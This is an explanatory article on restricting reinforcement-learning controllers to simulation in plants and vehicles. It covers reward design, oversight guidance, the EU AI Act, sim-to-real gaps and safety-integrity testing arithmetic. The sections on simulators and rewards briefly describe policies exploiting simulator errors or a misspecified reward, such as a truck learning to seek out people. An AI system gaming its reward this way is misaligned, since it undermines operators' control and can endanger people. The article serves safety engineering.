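# Restricting Reinforcement Learning to Simulation in Industrial and Automotive Control

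## What a reinforcement-learning controller is and what the restriction covers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of building a controller by trial and error. A computer program tries actions, a number scores each result, and training shifts the program towards the actions that earn the highest total score. Engineers have applied the method to robots, vehicles, power systems and chemical processes, mostly in simulation. Some organisations that run plants or build vehicles accept it as a development tool but keep it away from running equipment. Their restriction has four clauses:

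1. Engineers may use RL for simulation and training.
2. RL may not act in a production control loop (the repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and actuating on a plant or vehicle in service) unless the organisation guarantees human oversight.
3. Someone must audit the reward signal, the number that scores each step in training.
4. A policy, the trained function that turns measurements into actions, may not update itself.

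Whether engineering work breaks these rules depends on what "using RL" means, and defining that requires some knowledge of how an RL controller is developed.

### A heated tank

A controller might run a water tank in a factory. Cold water enters through a valve, an electric heater at the bottom warms it, and the warm water drains to the next stage. The operators want 2 metres of water at 60 °C. Once a minute, the controller reads the level and temperature, then sets the valve opening and heater power. The two settings interact because adding cold water raises the level but also cools the tank.

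The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reduces any such problem to three signals: states, actions and rewards. The chapter's "agent" and "environment" are what an engineer would call the controller and the plant. For the tank, the action is the pair of valve and heater settings. The state is the information the policy uses to choose that action. It usually has to include more than the latest readings, because you can't tell from one temperature reading whether the tank is warming or cooling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) therefore builds the state from current and past measurements, past actions and the distance from the setpoint (the target value).

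For the reward, *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the negative of the squared error as an example for setpoint problems. On the tank that could be:

reward = −(T − 60)² − 100 × (h − 2)²

where T is the temperature in °C and h the level in metres. One degree of error costs as much as ten centimetres. A perfect minute scores zero and every other minute scores less.

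Training does not chase the best reward at the next step. It maximises the expected value of a discounted sum of all the rewards to come, called the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Process control has no natural last step, so without discounting the sum of rewards could grow without limit.

A made-up example shows why the future terms matter. Suppose the level has sunk to 1.7 m while the temperature is exactly 60 °C. If the policy lets in just enough water to hold the level there, the reward is −9 every minute, and with γ at 0.9 the return is −9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −90. If it refills the tank instead, after one minute the level is 1.9 m but the cold water has lowered the temperature to 56 °C, so the reward is −17. A minute later the level is right and the temperature is back up to 58 °C, for a reward of −4,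 and from then on the error is zero. The return for refilling is −17 + 0.9 × (−4) = −20.6, so training with γ at 0.9 favours the refill. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and training would favour leaving the tank low for ever because −9 is higher than −17.

Training starts from a poor policy, often a neural network with random weights. The training program runs this policy, records states, actions and rewards, adjusts the weights so that actions with higher returns become more likely, and repeats this many times. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that estimate the value of each action from methods that adjust the policy directly; "actor-critic" methods combine the two. With any of these methods, the program has to try actions that look bad, since some of them will turn out to be good.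 A common approach is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. Random actions are harmless on a simulated tank, but on a real one they might include running the heater at full power with the inlet shut.

Training produces a policy, which is an ordinary mathematical function. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which maps each state to one action, from a stochastic policy, which maps each state to probabilities over actions. A policy is frozen if engineers fix its parameters before release and do not change them in operation. A frozen deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same state.

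### The controllers it would replace

Most factories would run this tank with PID control. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller takes the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes

output = k_p × e + k_i × (accumulated e) + k_d × (rate of change of e)

The first term responds to the current error, the second removes a lingering offset, and the third damps fast changes. The tank would need two such controllers, one for heater and temperature and one for valve and level, and in the simplest design the two work independently. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) attributes PID's success to the fact that it generally needs no model of the process and that engineers can tune it by well-established rules. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) surveyed its Industry Committee, and 91% rated PID's impact on industry as high. Formally,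 a PID controller is also a policy. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) writes it as a mapping from state to action whose parameters are the gains, the k values above. But an engineer can tell what each of the three gains does, which nobody can do for the thousands of weights in a typical neural network.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the tank and does its heavy computing during operation. Each minute it searches for the sequence of valve and heater settings that gives the smallest predicted error over, say, the next half hour. It applies the first setting, takes new readings and searches again. A limit such as "never above 80 °C" is a constraint on the search, and MPC can guarantee it to the extent that the model is right, as Reiter and colleagues point out. In the IFAC survey, 62% of respondents rated MPC's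 impact as high, and 85% expected a high impact five years later.

RL does its heavy computation before operation begins. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) reports that a trained policy needs negligible computation while it runs, whereas optimisation-based methods like MPC have a high computational load. However, it rates constraint handling as straightforward for optimisation and immature for RL, especially for constraints on the state, which include temperature limits.

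Later work has not removed the problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) states that RL lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction available in control theory, and reviews attempts to add them. One branch of RL is built around constraints, but *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2025) notes that its usual framework satisfies them in expectation, which is typically not enough for engineering systems. Satisfying a constraint in expectation means satisfying it on average, and a tank that averages 60 °C can still boil occasionally.

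### Where a learned policy could sit

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, uses a common scheme called the Purdue model to describe a plant's layers of control. The field devices are at the bottom. For the tank, these are the thermometer, level gauge, valve and heater. The next layer is local controllers, small industrial computers that run loops such as the two PID controllers. Supervisory control is above them and includes the operators' screens and the setpoints, with one level for a single process and a higher one for the whole site. The business networks are at the top and do not operate the equipment directly.

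Engineers keep the safety shutdown system independent of the control layers so that a fault in those layers cannot disable it. On the tank, it could be a separate temperature sensor with a relay that switches off the heater at 85 °C, whatever the controller commands. Putting a learned policy in the shutdown system would defeat the purpose of keeping it independent.

An RL policy can replace the local controllers and write the valve and heater settings itself, or it can sit in the supervisory layer and choose setpoints for the PID loops to follow. The bioreactor example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the supervisory design. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers drive the heating elements and motors. Bloor and colleagues find research on both designs. Much of the local work augments PID instead of replacing it, while work at higher levels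 usually has an economic aim, such as shifting production as electricity prices change. They also describe a hybrid in which an RL policy sets the schedule and an MPC system underneath keeps the process within its constraints.

Cars have similar layers under other names. Wheel-speed sensors, the steering motor and the brakes are the field devices. Electronic control units run the fast loops for brake pressure and motor torque, and in an automated car a planning computer above them chooses path and speed. The shutdown relay has no exact counterpart, because a car at motorway speed cannot safely be switched off; automatic emergency braking and an attentive driver come closest. A learned policy could run in the planner or in one of the fast loops. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on whether the actions in driving are the movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the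 torques at the tyres, or the choice of where to go. Anyone who writes a rule about a vehicle's "control loop" has to make the same decision.

### Five things that "using RL" can mean

An engineer who is using RL on the tank may be doing something quite harmless or something nobody knows how to certify.

The most harmless use of RL is to run it only in a simulator and never deploy the learned policy. The engineer might do this to find out how closely the tank could hold its temperature in principle, or whether a bigger heater would pay for itself.

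RL can also tune a conventional controller offline. In *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), the action is a set of three PID gains, the state is the loop's response to a step change under those gains, and the reward falls as that response departs from a target curve. If the tuning happens away from the plant, the plant receives only a PID controller with three new gains. But RL can keep tuning a conventional controller while the plant runs. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* describes a laboratory experiment in which an RL program on a PC kept updating the controller of the flow into a two-tank system.

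In advisory mode, a frozen policy proposes an action ("heater to 70%, valve to 40%") and a person decides whether to carry it out. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, has a matching autonomy level called "advice", at which operators must actively accept each suggestion. In shadow mode, a more cautious variant, the policy runs on live data and a log records its outputs, but nobody uses them.

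In closed-loop mode, the frozen policy's output goes to the valve and heater, or to the PID loops that drive them, without anyone approving each action. If the policy controls one actuator, or moves one parameter within preset bounds, Adelard would class it as "limited control", where an operator is expected to do some monitoring and can veto actions.

Online learning means that the policy's parameters keep changing during operation, based on the data it produces. Bloor and colleagues describe a version for bioprocesses in which training begins on an approximate model and continues on the process itself. Adelard thinks demonstrating the safety of continuously learning systems is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

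| Arrangement | Simulation and training allowed | No production loop without guaranteed oversight | Reward audit | No self-updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL in a simulator only | Allows it | Not relevant | Required | Not relevant |
| RL tunes a conventional controller offline | Allows it | Allows it: the loop contains only a conventional controller | Required | Allows it if a person releases the new gains |
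| Frozen policy, advisory mode | Allows the training | Allows it: a person approves each action | Required | Allows it |
| Frozen policy, closed-loop mode | Allows the training | Unclear: depends on what counts as "RL" and as "oversight" | Required | Allows it |
| Online learning | Does not cover it: training continues in the plant | Bars it unless the organisation guarantees oversight | Required | Bars it |

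Suppose the company rule reads "RL for simulation and training only". A team trains a tank policy in a simulator, freezes it, and connects it to the real valve and heater, as in the fourth row. It is unclear from the wording whether the team has broken the rule.

It can argue that it has not broken the rule, because RL is a training method and all the training took place in the simulator, where the rule allows it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states that RL methods "specify how the agent's policy is changed as a result of its experience", and this policy no longer changes. The plant manager will reply that the rule was meant to keep RL-made controllers, including this one, off the valve.

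The manager's reading makes more sense of the four clauses together. On the team's reading, the ban on production loops would cover only policies that learn while they run, which the ban on self-updating already covers. Even a policy with fixed parameters can create the hazard at the tank by calling for full heat with the inlet shut, if the simulator modeled the heater incorrectly. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* notes that a policy trained offline is optimal on the assumption that the training environment and the real one are identical.

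Still, the team is partly right. As Adelard stresses, test results apply only to the version tested, so they remain valid only while the policy is frozen. A rule that treats frozen and learning policies alike ignores this difference.

"Guaranteed human oversight" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that a person approves every action, which forbids closed-loop mode and leaves only advisory mode, or that a person watches and can stop the policy, which allows closed-loop mode wherever someone is on shift. A rule-writer who intends the manager's reading should write "a policy obtained by RL" instead of "RL", say whether choosing setpoints counts as acting in the loop, and say which kind of oversight is meant.

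## Who restricts reinforcement learning in control systems, and for what reasons

No industrial or automotive company appears to have published an AI policy with all four clauses of the restriction, though such policies may well exist, since companies keep many engineering rules private. The four-clause rule combines non-binding public recommendations from safety engineers, cybersecurity agencies, a car industry association and a defence think tank, each of which has recommended something close to one or more of the clauses. Most of these recommendations concern machine learning in general, meaning any method that fits a model to data, which includes RL.

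### Keeping learned models out of live control

In December 2025, CISA and eight other cybersecurity agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that run a physical process. This guidance comes closest to the clause on production loops. It advises owners of critical infrastructure to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". One reason is that AI software may respond too slowly for a fast loop. The other is safety, since a problem can grow before the operators notice it when AI influences control directly.

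The agencies use the word "limit" rather than "forbid", and they plainly expect some plants to let AI act. Where AI changes control logic, they want a person to step in at points set by safety thresholds or readings from separate sensors. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

Their table of AI uses in the layers of a plant is also cautious. It places predictive machine learning in the field, local-control and supervisory layers, and large language models in the business networks. On the heated tank, the thermometer would supply training data, one model would warn the operators that the heater was behaving oddly, and another would predict when it needed maintenance. The use closest to control is in the local controllers, where small pre-trained models may balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. No entry describes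 a learned policy setting a valve. But the table only gives examples, so omitting a use doesn't prohibit it. The guidance mentions RL only as one of several machine-learning techniques.

The agencies treat testing away from the plant as one stage of testing. Operators start on dedicated test infrastructure, move to realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then run further tests on the production system. The first clause of the restriction keeps RL out of the tests on the production system.

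Adelard came to its position through safety engineering. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned its study of how regulation could safely enable AI, and the study's advice does not bind nuclear operators. The consultancy recommends working out how to assure AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It thinks a learned model might be acceptable for optimising control settings within a fixed range if every combination of settings in that range is safe. On the tank, that could mean letting the policy choose any heater power up to 50% and any valve opening above 20%, if no combination of the two can boil the tank or make it overflow. The operator would still have to show that the policy is better than a conventional controller, because a random number generator inside the same limits would be just as safe.

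Only one of these documents is about RL specifically, and it isn't about plants or vehicles. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study by the research organisation RAND, looked at RL for the US Department of Defense. The intended use was command and control, where a long process leads to a few consequential decisions by a military commander. They found several obstacles:

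- The department lacks people with RL skills and struggles to keep those it trains.
- Larger applications need more data and bigger simulation models, and it becomes harder to define the training precisely.
- People are reluctant to trust a system whose decisions they can't follow.

Bunch and colleagues recommend starting with narrow AI on smaller problems and first finding out what advantage RL has over existing technology. They do not propose a ban. Their point about trust applies to some industrial uses more than others. They expect RL to have trouble with processes too large for a person to evaluate, which is much more of a concern for a policy that schedules a whole chemical site than for one that heats a tank.

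### Why the evidence is hard to produce

The most detailed reasons for caution come from functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning control equipment below a stated level. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* in 2024 with funding from the UK's defence laboratory. The document complements the formal standards, chiefly IEC 61508.

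Those standards set numerical targets for safety functions. A function that acts only when needed, such as the tank's shutdown relay, may fail at most once in ten demands at the lenient end of the scale and once in 100,000 at the strict end. For a function that runs continuously, the scale goes from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can establish the stricter rates by testing alone, so the standards also require analysis, in which engineers write down what the system must do, trace each requirement through the design to the finished product, and check every step.

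A learned policy breaks this chain because engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "never run the heater with the inlet shut" to particular weights. Under UK nuclear practice, a computer-based system should have both evidence of good development practice and an independent assessment. Adelard finds that machine learning weakens both. Good practice for developing AI is still unsettled, and independent assessors can often do little more than feed the model inputs and look at the outputs.

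Even that kind of testing reveals less about a learned policy than about ordinary software. Testers of a conventional program concentrate on boundary values, because they can predict from the code what happens in between. A learned function may have defects far from any boundary. A tank policy that works properly at 58 °C and 60 °C could, in principle, behave oddly at 59 °C. Errors are also hard to fix, because retraining to remove one changes the policy everywhere and may introduce others.

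These arguments are strongest for models that take in camera images or other very large inputs. The tank policy has only a handful of inputs, so an engineer could test it on a fine grid of levels and temperatures. The study allows for such cases, calling the difficulties effectively insurmountable with present technology "for all but the simplest applications". But it notes that if someone can specify the correct output for every input, conventional software can probably do the job. Plants therefore have the least need for RL in the applications where it is easiest to justify.

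The numerical targets apply to safety functions, and most control loops are not safety functions. On the tank, the targets apply to the shutdown relay. The policy can be much less reliable, as long as it cannot interfere with the relay or create a danger that the relay doesn't cover. The IET considers it a challenge to show this for AI, though it may be quite manageable on a simple tank. A car has no such relay, so its driving software has to do more to keep the car safe.

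For anyone who wants to use AI in a safety-related system, the IET sets out three options in order of preference:

1. Apply the existing safety standards to every part of the system that suits them.
2. Where that is impossible, find safety principles equivalent to those behind the standards, and justify the equivalence.
3. If that fails too, keep the AI to areas that do not affect safety, either with technical safeguards or with human oversight, for instance as a decision-support tool.

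The third option is close to the restriction, but the four-clause rule starts there, while the IET turns to it only after two attempts at approval have failed.

More specific standards might eventually make the second option easier. Adelard points to two publications from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI systems, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. The first is a technical report (TR), which provides information but sets no requirements, and the second is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses for material that is not yet a full international standard. The cybersecurity agencies add that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

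### Rewards and updates

The reward clause has less support. Adelard wants developers to justify that the reward function represents the requirements, so that a policy that meets all of them also earns the highest reward. The IET warns that an autonomous truck rewarded each time it detects a nearby person may learn to look for people. Bunch and colleagues include defining RL training precisely among the challenges that grow with the application. None of the three sets out a formal audit with a named auditor and a pass mark, so the composite rule is stricter on this point than its published counterparts.

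Published advice on self-updating is firmer, though not unanimous. The IET considers online learning that can affect safety inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards. Those standards require an impact assessment and fresh verification after any change to a safety-related system, before it goes back into operation, and a policy that changes while it runs skips both. The conflict arises because AI developers expect to improve a system gradually as new data arrives, whereas safety engineers try to get it right at the outset and then change it as little as possible. Adelard would limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate anything the system might learn to do.

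The cybersecurity agencies tell plant owners to update AI models continuously with new operating data, because a model becomes less accurate when the process no longer resembles its training data. They also tell owners to validate and refine models in simulation before deployment. A plant can follow both pieces of advice and still ban self-updating by retraining offline and having a person release each new version. A rule that freezes a policy permanently would prevent these updates, and could make the policy less safe over time on a plant whose pumps wear and whose raw materials vary.

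The car industry's guidance is looser. VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, is a non-binding recommendation to the association's members. It covers factories and quality departments and excludes AI in vehicle functions, such as a learned policy that steers a car. It suggests RL for optimising test strategies and for adapting quality processes dynamically. The second use could amount to online learning, depending on how a company implements it.

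Its advice on predictive maintenance sorts changes to a model into three classes:

- Retraining on new data needs documentation, and the new version can then go live without a new approval.
- A change to the model's inputs or thresholds also needs a test and an expert review.
- A new type of model, or a new use for the old one, needs a more extensive review.

Retraining produces a different model, so the first class permits something that the fourth clause probably forbids. The stakes are usually lower than in control because these models predict wear and failure, and a person must confirm the output in safety-relevant applications. But in VDA's worked example, on assembly robots and milling machines, the system can also adjust torque or feed speed and issue a warning signal. A company that combined the two pieces of advice could have a newly retrained model altering a machine before anyone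 had approved it.

### What binding law adds

The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to how it is used and does not ban RL as a training method. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must have human oversight. According to VDA, Article 17 also requires a documented quality management system for these systems, covering testing and validation, data management, risk management and monitoring in operation.

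Whether a plant controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component. In the 2024 text, the high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in machinery that an outside body must assess before sale. A learned policy that sets the tank's heater power might not be high-risk if an independent relay guards against overheating, but a learned policy that does the relay's job in a covered machine would be.

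The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and the later date to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The 2024 text put machinery in the second group, but a machine builder would need to confirm that the amended text still does before planning around the 2028 date.

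The 2024 Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The European Commission is to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The requirements therefore reach carmakers through those future rules, and the two dates do not apply to carmakers directly.

For automated driving, much of the relevant law comes from United Nations treaties. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, countries that apply a UN Regulation approve vehicles against it and recognise each other's approvals. Members have six months to object before a regulation takes effect, so Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty,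 whose members include the United States and China, and does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

### A ban or a demand for evidence

A ban applies however good the evidence is, whereas a requirement for evidence can be met. At present the two often have the same effect, because few RL controllers come with the evidence a safety assessor would want. Their effects will differ if the methods improve, and already do for simple systems. Suppose the tank team has tested its frozen policy on a fine grid of states, limited its outputs to a safe range and kept the shutdown relay independent. The team could take that case to an assessor under a requirement for evidence, but not under a ban.

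Nearly all the published advice calls for evidence rather than a ban. UK nuclear operators must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard points out that AI can sometimes lower those risks, for example by doing a task that would otherwise expose a worker to radiation. A ban would leave the worker exposed even if the controller had a good record. The IET's position on online learning comes closest to a ban, but it follows from a requirement to verify every change before use.

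A ban may still be wise for a company that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one. Judging evidence about a learned policy takes specialists, and if the US Department of Defense has trouble keeping them, a medium-sized chemical company probably will too. This reason for a ban no longer applies once the company hires or contracts someone who can judge the evidence.

The table compares the advice with each clause of the restriction.

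| Source and status | Simulation and training | Production control loop | Reward | Updates | Ban or evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelard: study for the UK nuclear regulator, not a rule | Doubts models trained only on simulated data | Possible if the whole system is demonstrably safe; start with limited control | Developers must justify that it represents the requirements | Learning in operation is unlikely to be justifiable | Evidence |
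| CISA and partner agencies: voluntary guidance | Test outside production first | Limit active control without a human in the loop | No specific advice | Update with new data; validate before deployment | Evidence, with a preference for human control |
| IET: professional guidance that complements standards | Simulation is one form of evidence; testing alone is not enough | Needs a safety argument where safety is at stake; otherwise keep AI away from safety | Warns that a poorly chosen reward can misdirect learning | Online learning that affects safety conflicts with conventional standards | Evidence; close to a ban for online learning |
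| VDA: non-binding recommendation to members | Test predictive-maintenance models in a controlled environment first | Excludes vehicle functions; a person confirms safety-relevant maintenance outputs | Not part of its account of RL | Retrained maintenance models can go live once documented | Evidence, with lighter rules for retraining |
| Bunch and colleagues: research advice to the US defence department | Warns that simulation needs grow with the application | Start with narrow uses; concerns military command, not plants | Warns that RL training is hard to define precisely | Not among its recommendations | Evidence |

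## Training and testing in simulation, and why the results may not hold in the plant

The first clause of the restriction lets engineers use RL in a simulator, a program that calculates how the plant would respond to each action. Mistakes there do no harm, and training is much faster. Ten million one-minute steps would take 19 years on the real tank, but about a week in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster.

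*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) argues that a system that is never allowed to do anything wrong may not learn what "safe" means, much as a child learns about hot surfaces by touching one. It suggests a "safe learning environment", in which models stand in for the people and equipment the system could harm, but warns that simulated environments differ from real ones. The resulting difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the real system is called the sim-to-real gap. People who test driverless cars also call it the reality gap, as in the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

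### Work that can stay in the simulator

Some uses of RL never transfer a learned policy from simulation to the plant. For example, RL can tune a PID controller offline. If the simulator's model of the tank was slightly wrong, an engineer can correct the three gains by hand during commissioning.

Operator training is another such use. Operators at many plants already rehearse faults on simulators, and an instructor usually picks the faults. An RL program could pick them instead, with a reward for every minute the simulated tank spends outside its limits. It might find that a sticking valve is easy to handle on its own but very confusing when the level gauge fails ten minutes later. The trainee then practises that combination, and the learned policy runs only in the simulator.

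RL can also be used to test vehicles in simulation. Crashes are so rare that a simulator reproducing ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues used RL to control the traffic around the car under test. The background vehicles learned when to cut in or brake to expose the car's weaknesses. Feng's team called the method "dense" because they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together.

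A test full of reckless drivers causes more crashes than ordinary traffic would, so the method weights each crash to correct for the extra danger. If a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads but once in 10 in the test, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted total is an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Feng's team tried this with a real automated car on test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles, and reported that testing went 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

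Later researchers have built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense RL to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the dense approach as evidence that learning-based search can actively expose failures, and applies the idea to the car's own driving policy. A policy that gets feedback only when it crashes learns slowly, so the framework uses a "risk field" to give it continuous safety guidance.

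The restriction allows all of this, because the tests use RL to attack the controller, never as the controller in service. A company that bans RL from its control loops can still use it to test the conventional controllers in them. However, the weighting is only as accurate as the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate will be wrong.

### Five ways for the simulator to be wrong

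The simplest way for a simulation to be wrong is in its dynamics, meaning how the plant responds to an action. Most engineers would begin by modelling the tank as perfectly mixed, with one temperature throughout. In a real tank with a heater at the bottom and cold water coming in, some parts are warmer than others, and the thermometer measures only one of them. The heater may also deliver 10% less than its rated power. A policy that learned exactly how much heat the simulated tank needs will keep falling short of the target temperature in the real one.

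Sensors also introduce errors. Suppose the thermometer sits in the outlet pipe, three minutes downstream of the tank, and the simulator leaves out the delay. At full power the heater warms the water by 2 °C a minute. The policy heats until the reading is 60 °C, as it learned to do, but by then the tank is at 66 °C. The overshoot reaches the thermometer three minutes later, so the policy again cuts the heat too late, and the temperature may swing up and down indefinitely. A policy trained on perfect readings can also respond to random noise of half a degree as if the temperature had changed, adjusting the heater every minute.

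Even an accurate simulator becomes less accurate as the plant wears. Limescale builds up on the heater and the valve starts to stick, but the simulator still models the tank as it was when it was measured, and the policy was trained for that tank. Wear also affects PID control, but the controller's integral term keeps adding heat until the error disappears, whatever the cause. A learned policy has no such term unless its designers provide one, for instance by including the accumulated error in the state.

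Rare events are harder because the simulator may not include them. For example, a wire comes loose and the thermometer reads 0 °C, or a cleaner opens a bypass valve that isn't on the drawings. Engineers can add such events once they think of them, but they can't get the frequencies right without data, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* notes that critical events on the road are rare and expensive to collect. A policy still produces an action during an event it wasn't trained on, and when the thermometer reads 0 °C, that action is quite likely to be full heat.

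The last problem comes from RL itself, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, and some of that reward may come from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated valve moves instantly and never wears out, the policy can learn to open and shut it every minute to keep the level within a millimetre of its target. The real valve takes 20 seconds to move and would break within weeks if used this way. Training can exploit a badly written reward in the same way. Choosing between policies makes the problem worse. A team that trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score will tend to pick one that benefits from the simulator's errors, so that score is probably too optimistic even if the average score is about right.

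This last problem makes simulation results less trustworthy for RL than for a PID controller. RL training can search millions of possible behaviours and select one that scores well only because of errors in the simulator, whereas an engineer designing a PID loop does not run such a search.

### Training on many simulators and testing on real hardware

Domain randomisation is meant to close the gap between simulation and the plant by training the policy on many slightly different simulators. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new tank at random. One has a heater that delivers 85% of its rated power and a thermometer with a two-minute delay, while the next has a sticky valve and noisy level readings. A policy can earn a high total reward only if it controls most of these tanks well. If its state includes past measurements and actions, it can also roughly infer the current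 tank's properties, because water warms more slowly with a weak heater.

Engineers have to decide how widely to vary the simulation's parameters. If simulated heater power ranges from 95% to 100% and limescale reduces the real heater to 80%, the training has not covered that case. If the range is 20% to 200%, the policy may become so cautious that the old PID controller performs better. Randomisation also covers only the properties someone thought to vary. If every simulated tank is perfectly mixed, the policy will learn nothing about hot and cold layers, however many tanks it trains on.

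Hardware-in-the-loop testing deals with a different part of the gap. Engineers load the policy onto the industrial computer that would run it in the plant and connect that computer to a simulated tank. The simulation sends the computer the same electrical signals that a real thermometer and gauge would, and the computer sends its commands back. This reveals faults that a software-only test misses, such as a calculation that takes too long, a reading in the wrong units, or a network connection that drops messages. Carmakers can do the same with a whole car on a test track, as Feng's team did.

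The water is still simulated, though, so this kind of test gives no new information about the mixing or the limescale. It also runs in real time because the hardware does, so testing a year of operation takes a year. This is a serious limitation when measuring how reliable the policy is.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a policy runs for n hours without a single dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is λ (lambda) per hour and failures are independent of each other, the probability of seeing none is

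P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A high λ makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so

upper bound on λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once per million hours requires about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or 342 years on a single plant. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The policy must also remain unchanged throughout the test.

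IEC 61508 divides its targets for continuously running safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. The table shows the failure rate a function must stay below at each level, and how much failure-free testing the 3 ÷ n rule would require to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one plant | Time on 100 simulators at 1,000 times real speed |
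|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 30 hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 12½ days |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years | 125 days |

The last column shows why simulation is attractive. A hundred simulators running at 1,000 times real speed produce 100,000 simulated hours every hour, so they complete the 3 million hours in 30. But the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulated world. All hundred simulators contain the same mistakes, so running more of them does not average those mistakes out.

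If a simulator leaves out a fault, no amount of simulated time will reveal it, and that one fault can be enough to make the policy miss its safety target. Suppose a loose thermometer wire makes the policy overheat the tank once in ten years, and the simulator doesn't include this fault. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so this fault alone puts the policy outside SIL 1.

One way to reduce the burden of real-world testing is to test many copies of the system at once. A thousand identical cars that each drive eight hours a day accumulate 3 million hours in a little over a year, so this kind of evidence is feasible to collect for a car fleet but not for a one-off chemical plant. The driving conditions need to vary, because a thousand cars on the same sunny motorway provide much less evidence than the same number of hours in varied conditions.

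The other way is to reduce how reliable the policy needs to be. On the tank, the SIL targets apply to the shutdown relay. If the policy drives the tank towards overheating less than once in 10,000 hours, and the relay independently fails at most once in 100 such demands, the tank overheats less than once in a million hours. Demonstrating the policy's rate then takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which is about 3½ years on one tank or four months on ten identical tanks. A driverless car has no such relay, so this approach helps much less there.

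Even a company that had the required hours would still have to give the safety assessor an analysis of the design. Carmakers face a further difficulty because the numerical targets in ISO 26262, their functional-safety standard, cover random hardware faults, not wrong decisions by a learned policy.

### Checking the simulator first

Simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, so moving a controller out of simulation has to begin with validating the simulator. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states that, for cars, test results have value in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) only if someone has also validated the tools that produced them, including the scenario generator, the sensor models, and even the dummy targets on the test track.

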